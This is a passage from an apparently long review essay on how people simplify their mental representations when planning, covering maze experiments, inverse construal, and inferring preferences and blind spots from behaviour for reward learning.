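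Ho, Cohen and Griffiths propose an explanation that adds a second kind of mental effort to the theory of value-guided construal. Including more detail still takes effort, but so does switching from one way of seeing the maze to another. To see how the two interact, suppose the route around a block takes 14 steps and the route through its notch takes 10, while keeping notches in mind takes 2 points of effort and changing one's picture takes 3.

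| Picture used so far | Value of staying with it | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Solid blocks | −14 | −10 − 2 − 3 = −15 |
| Blocks and notches | −10 − 2 = −12 | −14 − 3 = −17 |

Two people who differ only in their past experience can take different routes through the same maze, even though both want to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Someone used to solid blocks takes the long way, while someone used to notches takes the shortcut.

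A model with both costs accounted for people's routes, good and bad, and their response times. This is good evidence that past construals influence present ones, but weaker evidence that the persistence is rational. If the person in the example knew that eight mazes of this sort were coming, switching at once would give a total of −99, against −112 for never switching. Participants did not know what was coming. But someone who has stopped looking at notches also cannot find out that they have become useful, and would behave just like someone who found switching too much trouble.

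### The cost of choosing what to think about

Like anyone who plans with a simplified picture, the person with the solid-block picture can't learn whether a more detailed one would be worth the effort until they build it, plan with it and see how much better the plan is. By then they have already spent the effort that the simple picture was supposed to save.

Chen and colleagues designed their "just in time" model to avoid this regress, which quickly gets worse as a task grows. A maze with ten obstacles has 1,024 construals to score, and one with twenty has more than a million.

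One reply, from Ho's lecture, is to search the construals in order, starting with the empty one and gradually adding obstacles. If the best construal contains two of seven obstacles, only 29 construals are that size or smaller. This leaves far fewer construals to evaluate, but each one must still be scored using the full maze.

Reusing an old construal avoids the search, so the rigidity in the notched mazes may be a side effect of solving the regress with little computation. People also need a way to form a simplified picture of a maze they have never seen. The two other recent lines of work examine how they do this, one through visual attention and the other through mental simulation.

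### Nearness and the two sides of the maze

Attention could reduce the number of candidates before planning begins. Jason da Silva Castanheira, Christina Chang He, Nicholas Shea and Stephen Fleming tested this idea in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (final version July 2026). They reanalyzed the awareness ratings from Ho and colleagues' first two maze experiments and ran a new laboratory experiment with 35 people.

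The new experiment used 24 mazes with three obstacles on each side. In half of them, the obstacles that mattered for the route were mostly on one side. Participants saw each maze in four orientations, for 96 trials in all. They had six seconds to plan while keeping their eyes on the center of the screen. The obstacles then vanished, and participants navigated the maze from memory and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Eye tracking showed that most people kept their gaze still on most trials, so eye movements cannot explain the results.

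Neighboring obstacles tended to get similar awareness ratings. In the first reanalyzed dataset, an obstacle's rating was 0.26 points higher for each additional point given to its nearest neighbor. The figure was 0.29 for the second nearest obstacle and −0.13 for each of the two farthest. The new experiment showed the same pattern, and in the reanalyzed data it remained after the researchers accounted for how relevant each obstacle was. Value-guided construal does not predict this pattern, because an irrelevant obstacle is no more worth noticing when a relevant one is beside it. However, neighboring obstacles tend to be at similar distances from the route, so some of the pattern may come from where people planned to walk.

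People's awareness matched the predictions of value-guided construal more closely when the relevant obstacles were concentrated on the left or right side of the maze. People also finished these mazes faster and kept closer to the best route. In three of these twelve mazes, though, people on average paid more attention to the wrong side. Concentrating the relevant obstacles in the top or bottom half had no consistent effect.

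Neighboring obstacles had almost no influence on some people and a strong influence on others, who also showed a sharper difference between obstacles they noticed and obstacles they did not. A person's tendency to favor one side was quite stable. Its correlation between one-sided mazes and balanced mazes, where it has no obvious benefit, was 0.88.

To capture the effect of nearness, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues added a "spotlight" to the theory. They take the probability $P(i)$ that value-guided construal gives to obstacle $i$ and average it with the mean probability of its neighbors:

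$$P_{\text{spot}}(i)=\frac12\left[P(i)+\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j\in N(i)}P(j)\right]$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of other obstacles within three squares, and $n_i$ is how many there are. An obstacle with no neighbors keeps its original probability. If a relevant obstacle with a probability of 0.9 and an irrelevant one with a probability of 0.1 are each other's only neighbors, both end up at 0.5. So the formula predicts that people will sometimes overlook a relevant obstacle because of the obstacles near it.

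The spotlight version fitted the ratings better in all three datasets, by 85, 203 and 71 points on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra complexity. In the new experiment, it fitted better only in the balanced mazes, by 162 points, while the original theory fitted better in the one-sided mazes, by 42. Letting the spotlight's width vary from person to person improved the fit much further. However, seven of the 35 participants showed no usable effect of nearness, and the researchers urge caution because they had few trials per person.

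In the reviews published by eLife, one reviewer saw a "critical conceptual gap" in the reliance on self-reported awareness, since nothing showed that noticing an irrelevant obstacle makes anyone plan worse. The researchers replied that in the older data, average awareness of an obstacle correlated at 0.86 with how accurately people recalled it. They also added an analysis of performance, which surprisingly showed that people finished faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the predictions of value-guided construal. The researchers suspect that the layout of the maze influenced both speed and awareness. Most people did well, solving 95 percent of the mazes in under 20 seconds and within nine moves of the best route, which left little room to detect a harmful construal.

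Another reviewer called the spotlight model "psychologically implausible" because it calculates the ideal picture first and blurs it afterwards. All three reviewers were satisfied with the revised paper, but the formula still calculates the ideal picture before blurring it. It describes which obstacles people report noticing but doesn't explain how they avoid the regress. The researchers suggest that attention may act as an early filter, after which people select obstacles one by one as they imagine a route. eLife's editors judged the methods convincing and thought the modeling of attention "could be refined".

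### Adding obstacles as the simulation needs them

The just-in-time model of Chen and colleagues selects obstacles one by one in this way. In the earlier example with obstacles A and B, the planner imagines taking the direct route, sees that A is in the way, and plans a new route around it from there. No imagined step lands on B, so the planner never adds B to its simplified picture. It finishes with A alone, which is also the best construal under value-guided construal. To get there, it makes two plans and scores no construals.

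The choice of route is partly random. At each point in the search, the planner picks the next square $n$ to examine with probability

$$P(n)\propto\exp\{-(\alpha_d\,d(n)+\alpha_h\,h(n))\}$$

where $d(n)$ is the distance from the start, $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance to the goal that ignores obstacles, and the two weights determine how directly the search heads for the goal. Two people with the same goal can therefore imagine different routes.

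To find out how much effort this saves, Chen and colleagues generated 40 random mazes with five to ten obstacles each. They scored several planners on the length of the route, the number of squares examined and the number of obstacles kept in mind. The just-in-time planner did best under most weightings of these measures, and it kept fewer obstacles in mind on average than a value-guided planner. Building a picture gradually mainly saves memory, because each obstacle discovered along the way forces the planner to search again. When computation was weighted heavily and memory lightly, the best policy was therefore to include every obstacle from the start.

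The two theories disagreed most in a maze where the value-guided planner included every obstacle and the just-in-time planner included fewer than half. A walker with a value-guided plan may push forever against an obstacle they left out, so almost any omission looks disastrous. A just-in-time planner would see the obstacle and go around it. People can do this too, so the original value-guided theory probably overstates how much they need to have in mind before setting out.

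The most direct test used a different task. In the first of two experiments, 220 people looked at a picture of a ball above a set of obstacles, predicted where the ball would land, and then said which of two positions an obstacle had been in. Average recall for each obstacle correlated at 0.87 with the predictions of the just-in-time model and 0.82 with those of value-guided construal. Since the two models made very similar predictions here, Chen and colleagues designed a second experiment, with 50 people, to distinguish between them. The ball was almost certain to hit some obstacles, but it would have landed in the same bucket without them. It had only about an even chance of hitting others, but hitting one would change which bucket it landed in.

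People remembered obstacles that made no difference to the outcome better than those that could change it, the opposite of what value-guided construal predicts. With settings carried over from the first experiment, the just-in-time model's predictions correlated with recall at 0.84, and value-guided construal's at −0.65. Another control experiment, with 100 people, used pairs of nearly identical scenes in which swapping the entrance and exit of a "teleporter" changed the ball's path. People recalled the obstacles on the path 69 percent of the time and did no better than chance on the rest, so memory depended more on the imagined motion than on how the scene looked.

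These results are strong evidence against the idea that people represent only what affects the outcome, at least when they predict how something will move. They apply less directly to planning, because someone planning a route can abandon it as soon as they see a problem, while someone predicting a ball's fall has to follow it through every bounce. Chen and colleagues also had to devise their own measure of a construal's value for the falling ball, because the original theory was about choosing actions.

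Chen and colleagues' own model has so far been tested only under favorable conditions. In both tasks, everything stays visible, only one object moves, and things affect each other only when they are close together. A quick look at the next square is enough in these tasks, but a driver who looked only a short way ahead would not see that a truck is blocking a bridge several miles away. Chen and colleagues expect that in familiar places people combine this local checking with memories of earlier trips.

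### Omitted obstacles and omitted openings

In the experiments with plain mazes, a person who leaves out an obstacle thinks that an impossible move is possible. The experiments with notched blocks involve the opposite mistake, where a person leaves out an opening and so rules out a move that is possible. An observer who sees only behavior will find the second mistake much harder to detect.

Suppose that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ in the demonstrator's picture but not in reality, because the demonstrator has overlooked a wall. If the plan uses that move, the demonstrator walks into the wall and stays in $s$. The observer sees the collision, which is unlikely to be deliberate, and the demonstrator learns that the wall is there.

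When a demonstrator overlooks an opening, they never try to go through it, because the move works in reality but not in their picture. They take the long way around, and since every move turns out as they expected, they learn nothing about the opening. An observer who knows about the opening sees a competent person pass up a shortcut, and can easily conclude that the person dislikes the shortcut or enjoys the longer walk.

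More observations of the same kind barely help to distinguish a demonstrator who has not noticed the notch from one who dislikes it. Suppose the choice between the 14-step route around a block and the 10-step route through its notch is noisy-rational with $\beta=1$. A demonstrator who knows about the notch and just wants to arrive soon takes the long route with probability 0.018, so a few walks by that route are enough to rule out this explanation. A demonstrator who knows about the notch but dislikes squeezing through it, with a penalty of 10 points, takes the long route with probability 0.998. One who has not noticed the notch always takes the long route. After ten walks by the long route, the evidence favors the demonstrator who has not noticed the notch over the one who dislikes it by a factor of only 1.03.

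An overlooked opening can also change which goal a person pursues. Someone who thinks of an arcade as a solid building may go to a café on their side of it, although they would prefer the one just beyond. An observer sees no detour that would hint at the mistake, so the person appears to prefer the nearer café.

The just-in-time model suggests another reason why overlooked openings last. The planner checks the real scene for collisions, and when an imagined route runs into a block, it adds that block to its representation. If it represents a notched block as solid, all later routes go around the block, so the planner never checks the notch again. With practice, people should therefore notice overlooked obstacles sooner than overlooked openings. If so, experienced demonstrators may still be missing many openings, even though their smooth behavior looks like the best data for inferring what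 people want.

The original formula for value-guided construal cannot represent an overlooked opening. Each obstacle in a construal only rules moves out, so forgetting one can make a person expect more moves to work, but never fewer. To describe someone who misses a notch, the theory has to let them replace a detailed block with a simpler, solid one, as in the notched mazes. An observer who considers only which obstacles a demonstrator has forgotten will not consider that the demonstrator took the long route because they overlooked the notch.

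The contrast is less sharp when a mistake has uncertain consequences or when there is no easy alternative. The person standing in the bike lane has overlooked a danger, but the chance of a collision is one in ten, so on most mornings nothing goes wrong. Duncker's participants overlooked an opening, a possible use of the box, but their trouble was obvious because they had no other good way to mount the candle and kept trying and failing. Nobody would infer that they wanted the candle on the table. An overlooked opening is hardest to detect when the demonstrator has a second-best option that works.

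### How much optimality to assume

An observer can safely assume that people simplify in tasks like these. Several research groups have found evidence of it in memory tests, mouse movements, routes and response times. The assumption that people simplify optimally has much less support. Their simplified pictures also depend on which picture they used before, which things happen to be near each other and which route they imagined first, and they vary from person to person.

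An experiment on a different kind of task fits this assessment, because people moved toward a good level of simplification but did not reliably reach it. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), 70 people learned how the properties of flasks affected one another, and chose at each step how finely to observe them. A medium level of detail was just sufficient for the task. People chose it more often as the experiment went on, but only 43 percent of the time overall. They chose finer detail 38 percent of the time and coarser detail 19 percent.

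An observer who assumes that people simplify optimally can make the same mistake as one who assumes that they see everything. Noticing the notch saves four steps, so if it takes only 1 point of effort, an ideal planner will notice it. Under the softmax rule for choosing construals, at the $\alpha=0.1$ used by Ho and colleagues, the chance that the demonstrator has overlooked the notch is less than one in a trillion, so the observer will conclude that anyone who takes the long route must dislike it. At $\alpha=1$ the chance of an oversight rises to about 5 percent. If the observer also allows for a demonstrator who is used to solid blocks, and deducts 2 points for detail and 3 for switching, it rises to 73 percent.

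The conclusion about what the person wants thus depends heavily on assumptions about mental effort that an observer cannot determine from the route alone. The observer can try to estimate that effort and the person's biases from behavior in many situations, as Banerjee and colleagues do for drivers. Without such estimates, the observer should give a reasonable probability to simplifications that are worse than the best one, including those that leave the demonstrator noticeably worse off.

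## Inferring a preference and a blind spot together

An observer who suspects that a demonstrator has overlooked an opening has to infer, from the same behavior, both what the demonstrator wants and which mental representation of the task they planned with. Rane and colleagues call this problem inverse construal. In their main example, Alice wants a cup of coffee. A family-run bakery has delicious coffee and her favorite pastry, while a fast-food place has a line and charges too much for coffee that is only decent. She strongly prefers the bakery and would go there whatever the distance. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard that can be reached only through buildings she thinks are locked. Alice hasn't noticed that some of them are unlocked, so she gets her coffee at the fast-food place. An observer who knows about the unlocked buildings sees her pass up the bakery.

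To allow for what Alice missed, the observer gives a probability to each combination of a reward function $R$ and a set of simplified dynamics $\tilde T$:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\;\propto\;P(R,\tilde T)\,\prod_t \pi_{R,\tilde T}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The observer multiplies the prior probability of each combination by the probability of the recorded actions given that combination, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

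The policy $\pi_{R,\tilde T}$ is still noisy-rational, but relative to the demonstrator's own picture of the task. An observer who only cares about the preference can then add up the probabilities over all the construals:

$$P(R\mid\zeta)=\sum_{\tilde T}P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)$$

Standard IRL is the special case in which the observer is certain from the start that $\tilde T=T$. This reward-only observer assigns zero probability to Alice having missed something. Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero, so the probability stays at zero however much of her behavior the observer sees.

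### One open bakery and two closed courtyards

Rane and colleagues turned the story into mazes with notched blocks, like those that Ho, Cohen and Griffiths used to study rigid planning. A pink square stands for the bakery, a yellow square for the fast-food place, the blocks for buildings, and the notches for unlocked buildings. The researchers simulated four demonstrators, one for each combination of two preferences (pink or yellow) and two construals (one that includes the notches and one in which every block is solid). Each demonstrator went through three mazes.

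In one maze, a walker can reach the pink goal without using a notch. In the other two, blocks surround the goal, and a walker can reach it only through a notch. A demonstrator who prefers pink but doesn't see the notches therefore visits pink once and yellow twice. From these three routes, the reward-only observer confidently but wrongly inferred that yellow had the higher reward. The joint observer, which inferred the reward and the construal together, correctly identified pink as the goal with the higher reward.

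An example with invented probabilities can show how the same routes lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose that a person who thinks they can reach both places goes to the one they prefer with probability 0.95, and that a person who thinks they can reach only the fast-food place always goes there. Alice goes to the bakery in the open maze and to the fast-food place in both closed mazes.

| Alice's preference and knowledge | Bakery in the open maze | Fast food in each closed maze | All three trips |
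|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows the openings | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Prefers fast food, knows the openings | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Prefers the bakery, has missed the openings | 0.95 | 1 | 0.950 |
| Prefers fast food, has missed the openings | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 |

The reward-only observer considers just the top two rows. Neither explains the trips well, but one odd trip by a fast-food lover is 19 times as probable as two odd trips by a bakery lover. If the two rows start out equally probable, the observer ends up 95 percent sure that Alice prefers fast food. The joint observer considers all four rows. If these start out equally probable, the observer ends up 91 percent sure that Alice prefers the bakery and 95 percent sure that she has missed the openings.

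The joint observer infers that Alice probably prefers the bakery mainly from her single visit to it in the open maze. In the closed mazes, someone who has missed the openings goes to the fast-food place whatever they prefer, so those trips are no evidence about that person's preference. But the observer can't rule out that Alice knows about the openings, in which case the trips are evidence against her preferring the bakery. From the two closed mazes alone, the observer would therefore assign a probability of only 35 percent to her preferring the bakery. Her choice in the open maze, where both places are plainly within reach, raises that probability to 91 percent.

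The two observers' inferences diverge further with more trips in closed mazes. After one visit to the open bakery and ten trips to the fast-food place, the reward-only observer's odds that the demonstrator prefers fast food are more than 300 billion to one, while the joint observer assigns a 92 percent probability to a preference for the bakery.

Economists have used a similar strategy to infer beliefs from a known preference. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. This was possible because the researchers could safely assume that the servers wanted to win. The open maze makes Alice's preference nearly as clear as the tennis players', so the closed mazes can reveal what she believes. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2021 theorem that an observer can recover a person's rewards,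 up to a constant, by watching the person in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics. But the theorem applies to a person who knows how both environments work, so an observer who was wrong about what Alice knew could not rely on it.

The table shows only the destination of each route, but the simulated observers used every step. The steps provide further evidence about the construal, because a person who walks around a block when its notch would be quicker has probably not seen the notch, whatever their goal. Neither observer's model included the possibility that Alice knows the buildings are open but dislikes cutting through them, which would lead to the same three destinations.

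### How likely a blind spot was to begin with

The 91 percent figure depends on assuming that Alice was as likely to miss the openings as to notice them. If the joint observer assumes that one person in twenty misses them, the same trips make the bakery only 52 percent likely. If it assumes that one person in a hundred does, the figure falls to 21 percent, and it makes the same mistake as the reward-only observer, with somewhat less confidence.

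What Alice wants and what she notices may also be connected. Rane and colleagues take the idea of a construal from value-guided construal, which predicts that people tend to notice what is useful to them. Except as shortcuts, the openings are useful only to someone who wants to reach the bakery, so if Alice has missed them, that is some evidence that she doesn't want to go there. The joint prior $P(R,\tilde T)$ can represent this connection, but an observer who assumes that a blind spot is equally likely under every preference leaves it out.

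To see how much the connection matters, suppose each person values their preferred place 3 points more than the other, which gives roughly the 0.95 in the table at $\beta=1$. Suppose also that keeping the openings in mind takes 2 points of effort. A bakery lover then gains 1 point by noticing them, and a fast-food lover loses 2. Under the softmax rule for choosing construals with $\alpha=1$, the bakery lover misses the openings with probability 0.27 and the fast-food lover with probability 0.88. The joint observer still assigns an 84 percent probability to Alice preferring the bakery.

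At $\alpha=0.1$, a bakery lover misses the openings about once in 22,000 times, and the joint and reward-only observers both give the bakery a probability of 5 percent. Inverse construal therefore prevents the mistake only if the observer allows for oversights that value-guided construal makes very unlikely, such as the ones people made in the rigid-planning experiments.

### How people interpreted the same routes

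Rane and colleagues also showed 100 people animated replays of the routes. For each of the four simulated demonstrators, participants judged two statements true or false: that the walker realized they could go through notches, and that the walker preferred the pink goal to the yellow one.

| Demonstrator | People who got the preference right | Joint observer | Reward-only observer |
|---|---|---|---|
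| Sees notches, prefers pink | 99% | Right | Right |
| Does not see notches, prefers pink | 70% | Right | Wrong |
| Sees notches, prefers yellow | 98% | Right | Right |
| Does not see notches, prefers yellow | 98% | Right | Right |

The only hard case is the demonstrator in Alice's position, which 70 out of 100 people got right, well above chance. People's judgments of the preferences correlated at 0.970 with the joint observer's and at 0.757 with the reward-only observer's.

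Each of these correlations is based on only four points, so they are less precise measures of fit than they look, and they add almost nothing to the table. Rane and colleagues scored "true" as 1 and "false" as −1, and people's average scores for the statement that the walker preferred pink were 0.98, 0.40, −0.96 and −0.96. An observer who was always right and completely certain would score 1, 1, −1 and −1, which has a correlation of 0.970 with people's averages. An observer who was just as certain but wrong in the hard case would score 1, −1, −1 and −1, and the correlation would be 0.757. The published figures therefore show little more than that the joint observer got four cases right and the reward-only observer got three. They also obscure a difference in the hard case, where the joint observer seems to have been nearly certain while three people in ten disagreed with it.

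The instructions gave participants a lot of help. They warned that notches can be hard to see and that walkers might not be paying attention to them, and they stated that each person always picks their preferred goal if they think it is accessible. With this information, the hard case takes only a short deduction. The walker went to pink when the way was open, so they prefer pink, and pink must have seemed out of reach in the mazes where they went to yellow. Surprisingly, 30 people still got it wrong. They may have just counted visits, as the reward-only observer in effect does.

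The experiment is therefore good evidence that most people can reason about a blind spot once they are told to expect one, but much weaker evidence that they would think of one unprompted. The joint observer had a similar advantage, because the researchers gave it only two construals to choose between, one of which was always correct.

### Diners with false beliefs

Earlier research gives a better idea of what people infer without such hints. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modeled diners walking through a small grid of streets to a restaurant. The diners may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open and may give in to temptation on the way. In one case, the diner takes a roundabout route toward a noodle shop that turns out to be closed and ends up at a vegetarian café. The diner might have wanted noodles and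 not known that the shop was closed, or might have gone the long way to avoid walking past a donut store.

Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain either this route or another one, in which the diner passes a donut store near the starting point and stops at a second one farther away. They did not tell people what the diner preferred or that the diner's beliefs were accurate. People cited false beliefs or plain preferences more than temptation. One person wrote that the diner "did not know there was a closer location". So people sometimes think of ignorance unprompted, at least when a closed shop or an oddly distant store makes the route hard to explain otherwise. Alice's trips to the fast-food place look ordinary, so an onlooker has less reason to wonder what she missed.

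The same study contains a case in which the most frequent choice may not be the preferred one, this time because of temptation. A diner visits a donut store twice and the vegetarian café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 to the café being the diner's real preference, because someone who planned to eat at the café can still give in to a nearby donut at the last moment. Of 50 people, 27 (54 percent) agreed. Evans and colleagues point out that this is a majority, but it is close to the 25 expected if people had answered at random.

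*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) shows why an observer should infer beliefs and desires together. In its example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. People infer that he was hoping to find a Mexican truck, which isn't there that day. An observer who assumes that he knew where every truck was can't explain why he walked around the building.

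Baker and colleagues showed 16 people many such scenes, analyzed 73 of them, and compared the answers with two models. One model inferred the student's beliefs and desires together, and the other assumed he knew the truth. The joint model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, compared with 0.72 and −0.02 for the other model. Wrongly assuming that the student knew the truth therefore also worsened the inferences about what he wanted. A third method used only simple features of the student's movements. It nearly matched the joint model on beliefs, at 0.77, but only after the researchers fitted ten weights to the data, and it had the lowest correlation on desires, at 0.62.

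Researchers still use this approach. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) describes inverse planning as a standard model of how people understand each other, and illustrates it with someone who walks past two food trucks to reach a third. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) recruited 222 people for a treasure-hunting game in which players decided when it was worth watching another player to find out where a hidden object was. A model that inferred the other player's goal predicted how long participants would watch, with a correlation of 0.83. But participants knew that the other player was an expert who knew exactly where the object was, so the game shows how useful another person's knowledge can be to an observer but does not test whether people can tell when that knowledge is missing.

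Baker and colleagues assume that anything in the student's line of sight becomes part of his picture of the world, so he can only be wrong about what is hidden. Inverse construal also allows a person to miss something in full view, as Alice may miss the notches in the mazes. The memory experiments of Ho and colleagues give good reason to think that people often do.

### What the performance bound can tell us

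Besides the simulations, Rane and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for modeling construals. They take a theorem from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, and apply it to two machines that learn from the same demonstrator. One takes the demonstrator's construal into account and learns the policy $\hat\pi^{\text{con}}$. The other assumes the true dynamics and learns $\hat\pi^{\text{std}}$. The difference between the values of these policies on the true task is then at most

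$$\big|V^{\hat\pi^{\text{con}}}-V^{\hat\pi^{\text{std}}}\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\big\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1$$

Here $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty available in a single step. The last factor is the distance between the true dynamics and the dynamics the demonstrator assumes. Each state and action has a sum of the absolute differences between the true and assumed probabilities of every next state, and the distance is the largest of these sums. Rane and colleagues conclude that the risk of ignoring construals grows rapidly with the size of the rewards, the weight given to the future and this distance.

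For a blind spot like Alice's, however, the formula gives no information. Moving into a notch really takes a walker into the notch with probability 1, while Alice expects to stay where she is with probability 1. The probabilities differ by 1 for each of these two outcomes, so the distance is 2, the largest possible. With a discount rate of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the bound is

$$\frac{0.9\times 1}{(1-0.9)^2}\times 2=180$$

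But every policy in such a task is worth between −10 and $1/(1-0.9)=10$, so two policies can differ by at most 20, and a guarantee that they differ by at most 180 rules nothing out. Because the formula takes the maximum over all states and actions, it also gives the same 180 for someone who has missed one notch in an entire city as for someone who is wrong about every street.

The bound is informative only if it is below 20, which requires a distance of less than 0.22. The demonstrator's expectations for every move must then be within 11 percentage points of the truth. The person in the bike lane barely meets this condition, because ignoring a one in ten chance of a collision gives a distance of 0.2 and a bound of 18. In general, the distance must be less than $2(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, so the bound becomes less useful as the demonstrator looks further ahead. At a discount rate of 0.99, expectations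 must be within about 1 percentage point of the truth.

Both papers call the bound tight, and Viano and colleagues support this with an example in which a single choice leads permanently to a state with a reward of 1 or to one with a reward of −1. The actual loss is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance, which comes to 18 at a discount rate of 0.9 and a distance of 2. This is the largest loss possible in the example, but it is a tenth of the bound. The example therefore shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but not that it can grow with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$, as the formula might suggest.

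Viano and colleagues' theorem also describes a somewhat different situation, in which the demonstrator and the learner are in different environments, such as a person who drives one car while a machine learns to drive another. Alice instead plans in an imagined city and walks in the real one. This difference doesn't matter for an overlooked opening, because her plan never uses the move that would work differently in the two cities. If she had overlooked a wall, she would walk into it in the real city but not in the imagined one, and the theorem would not describe the behavior the observer sees.

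Even where the theorem applies, it bounds only the loss from copying Alice in the same city. The learner in the theorem matches how often the demonstrator visits each place, so a machine that learned from Alice would also go to the fast-food place and would lose only what she loses. Using the inferred reward function in a different place is more dangerous. Rawat and Rust explain that two reward functions can produce the same behavior under one set of dynamics and different behavior under another. If the city opened a gate into the courtyard, a machine that had inferred that Alice prefers fast food would still take her to the fast-food place, and the bound does not cover that loss.

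An upper bound also cannot show that anything goes wrong, since it only limits how bad things can get. The mazes are better evidence for modeling construals, because the reward-only observer inferred the wrong preference in them.

Viano and colleagues propose a remedy that works without the observer knowing what the demonstrator believed. During training, an imaginary opponent takes control of the learner with some fixed probability and makes the worst available move, so the learner has to find a policy that still works if the dynamics are somewhat different. In their simulated grids, this method held up much better than standard IRL as the mismatch grew, though it sometimes did slightly worse when the mismatch was small. However, the opponent's probability of taking control has to be about half the distance between the two sets of dynamics. For a completely overlooked notch, that probability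 is 1 and the learner would have no control, so the method can protect against many small errors about how the world works but not against a blind spot like Alice's.

### More than two construals

Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-written pair of construals would be "clearly insufficient" outside their mazes. In the mazes, they knew in advance which feature a demonstrator might miss, but in the real cases they hope to cover, it could be almost anything. For example, people who don't apply for financial support may not know they are eligible, and a shopper who buys an expensive product may not know there is a cheaper one. An observer can test for a blind spot only if at least one of the construals it considers has that blind spot.

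Since the paper appeared in 2023, researchers have taken its question in several directions. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) widens the argument from overlooked features to concepts in general. It proposes that people and AI systems need to share the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can try to align their values. It is a position paper, so it does more to broaden the argument behind the bakery example than to support it with evidence.

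Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid listing construals. They collect examples of behavior for which the reward is already known and train a system to predict the reward from the behavior. The system can learn from these examples how behavior relates to what people want, so nobody has to specify whether the demonstrators were forgetful, clumsy or badly informed. The method came close to the best possible score on an existing test with suboptimal demonstrators. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, however poor they were.

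However, new demonstrators have to behave like the ones in the training examples. To interpret Alice's trips correctly, the system would need examples of many people whose taste in coffee was already known, and the share of them who miss the openings would have to be about the same as in Alice's city. If the training examples came from a city where everyone knows which buildings are unlocked, the system would learn that people who go to the fast-food place prefer it.

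Two other groups explicitly model the demonstrator's attention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes robots that look for features the demonstrations leave unclear and ask for new demonstrations that focus on them. Banerjee and colleagues apply construals to driving, where a person might leave out other cars, and try to estimate each driver's tendency to overlook them.

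## Estimating what a driver fails to notice

An observer who already knows what a person wants can more easily infer what that person fails to notice. Banerjee and colleagues study driving because nearly every driver wants to arrive without hitting anything. Drivers differ, though, in which objects they tend to keep in mind. Someone with years of experience in North Dakota has probably learned to watch for ice, while someone from southern California may overlook it even in plain view. Banerjee and colleagues use the term "attention-aware inverse planning" for the problem of estimating such tendencies from a person's actions.

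### Adding habits to the choice of construal

Their model of the driver is value-guided construal with an extra term for habit:

$$P_\lambda(C\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\{\mathrm{VOR}(s,C)+H_\lambda(s,C)\},\qquad H_\lambda(s,C)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_i(s,C)$$

Here $C$ is the construal, the set of objects the driver has in mind. Its value of representation, VOR, is the resulting plan's score on the real road, minus 1 point per object in $C$. The function $\phi_i$ counts the objects of type $i$ in the construal, and the weight $\lambda_i$ is the number of points that habit adds for each one. If $\lambda_{\text{ice}}$ is −10, a driver will probably overlook a patch of ice unless noticing it raises the plan's score by more than 11 points. The formula omits $\alpha$, which would adjust how reliably people choose the better construal, so $\alpha$ is effectively 1.

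The first tests use a small grid called DrivingWorld. The driver loses 1 point for moving one or two squares up the grid and 2 points for moving diagonally, and earns 100 points for reaching the goal. The driver loses 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car or a wall, which also ends the trip. Ice has no penalty of its own, but a car that drives onto it slips to the left or right with probability 0.4.

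Suppose one patch of ice lies between two cones and another between two parked cars, and the driver loses 2 points by steering around either patch. Driving over the ice between the cones loses 4 points on average, so noticing it saves 2. Hitting a parked car loses about 200 points, including the reward the driver no longer collects at the goal. Driving over the ice between the parked cars therefore loses about 80 points, so noticing it saves about 78. The table gives the probability that the driver has each patch in mind.

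| Weight for ice | Ice between cones | Ice between parked cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | nearly 1 |
| −10 | 0.0001 | nearly 1 |
| −100 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

A driver with a moderate bias thus overlooks ice only where it does little harm. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with their own scene of two ice patches, where a driver with a weight of −10 crosses one patch and a driver with a weight of −100 crosses both.

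The observer sees the driving but not the construal, so the probability of a trip $\zeta$ has to include every construal that could have produced it:

$$P(\zeta\mid\lambda)=\sum_C\Big[\prod_t\pi_C(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\,P_\lambda(C\mid s_1)$$

The product in brackets is the probability that someone planning with construal $C$ would take the recorded actions. The observer weights it by the probability that a driver with habits $\lambda$ would pick that construal at the start, then sums the results over construals. The observer then looks for the $\lambda$ that makes all the recorded trips most probable.

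In the example, anyone who drives over the ice between the cones must have left that ice out of their construal. Five such crossings have a probability of about 0.001 if the weight is 0 and nearly 1 if it is −10, so the observer can rule out an unbiased driver. But the crossings are just as probable at −100. To distinguish −10 from −100, the observer has to watch the same driver approach the ice between the parked cars.

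### Why the most dangerous blind spots are hard to measure

To test the method, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and picked each driver's weights for ice, cones and parked cars at random between −50 and 50. Every driver made 125 trips, five in each of 25 scenes. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but its estimates for parked cars were less accurate.

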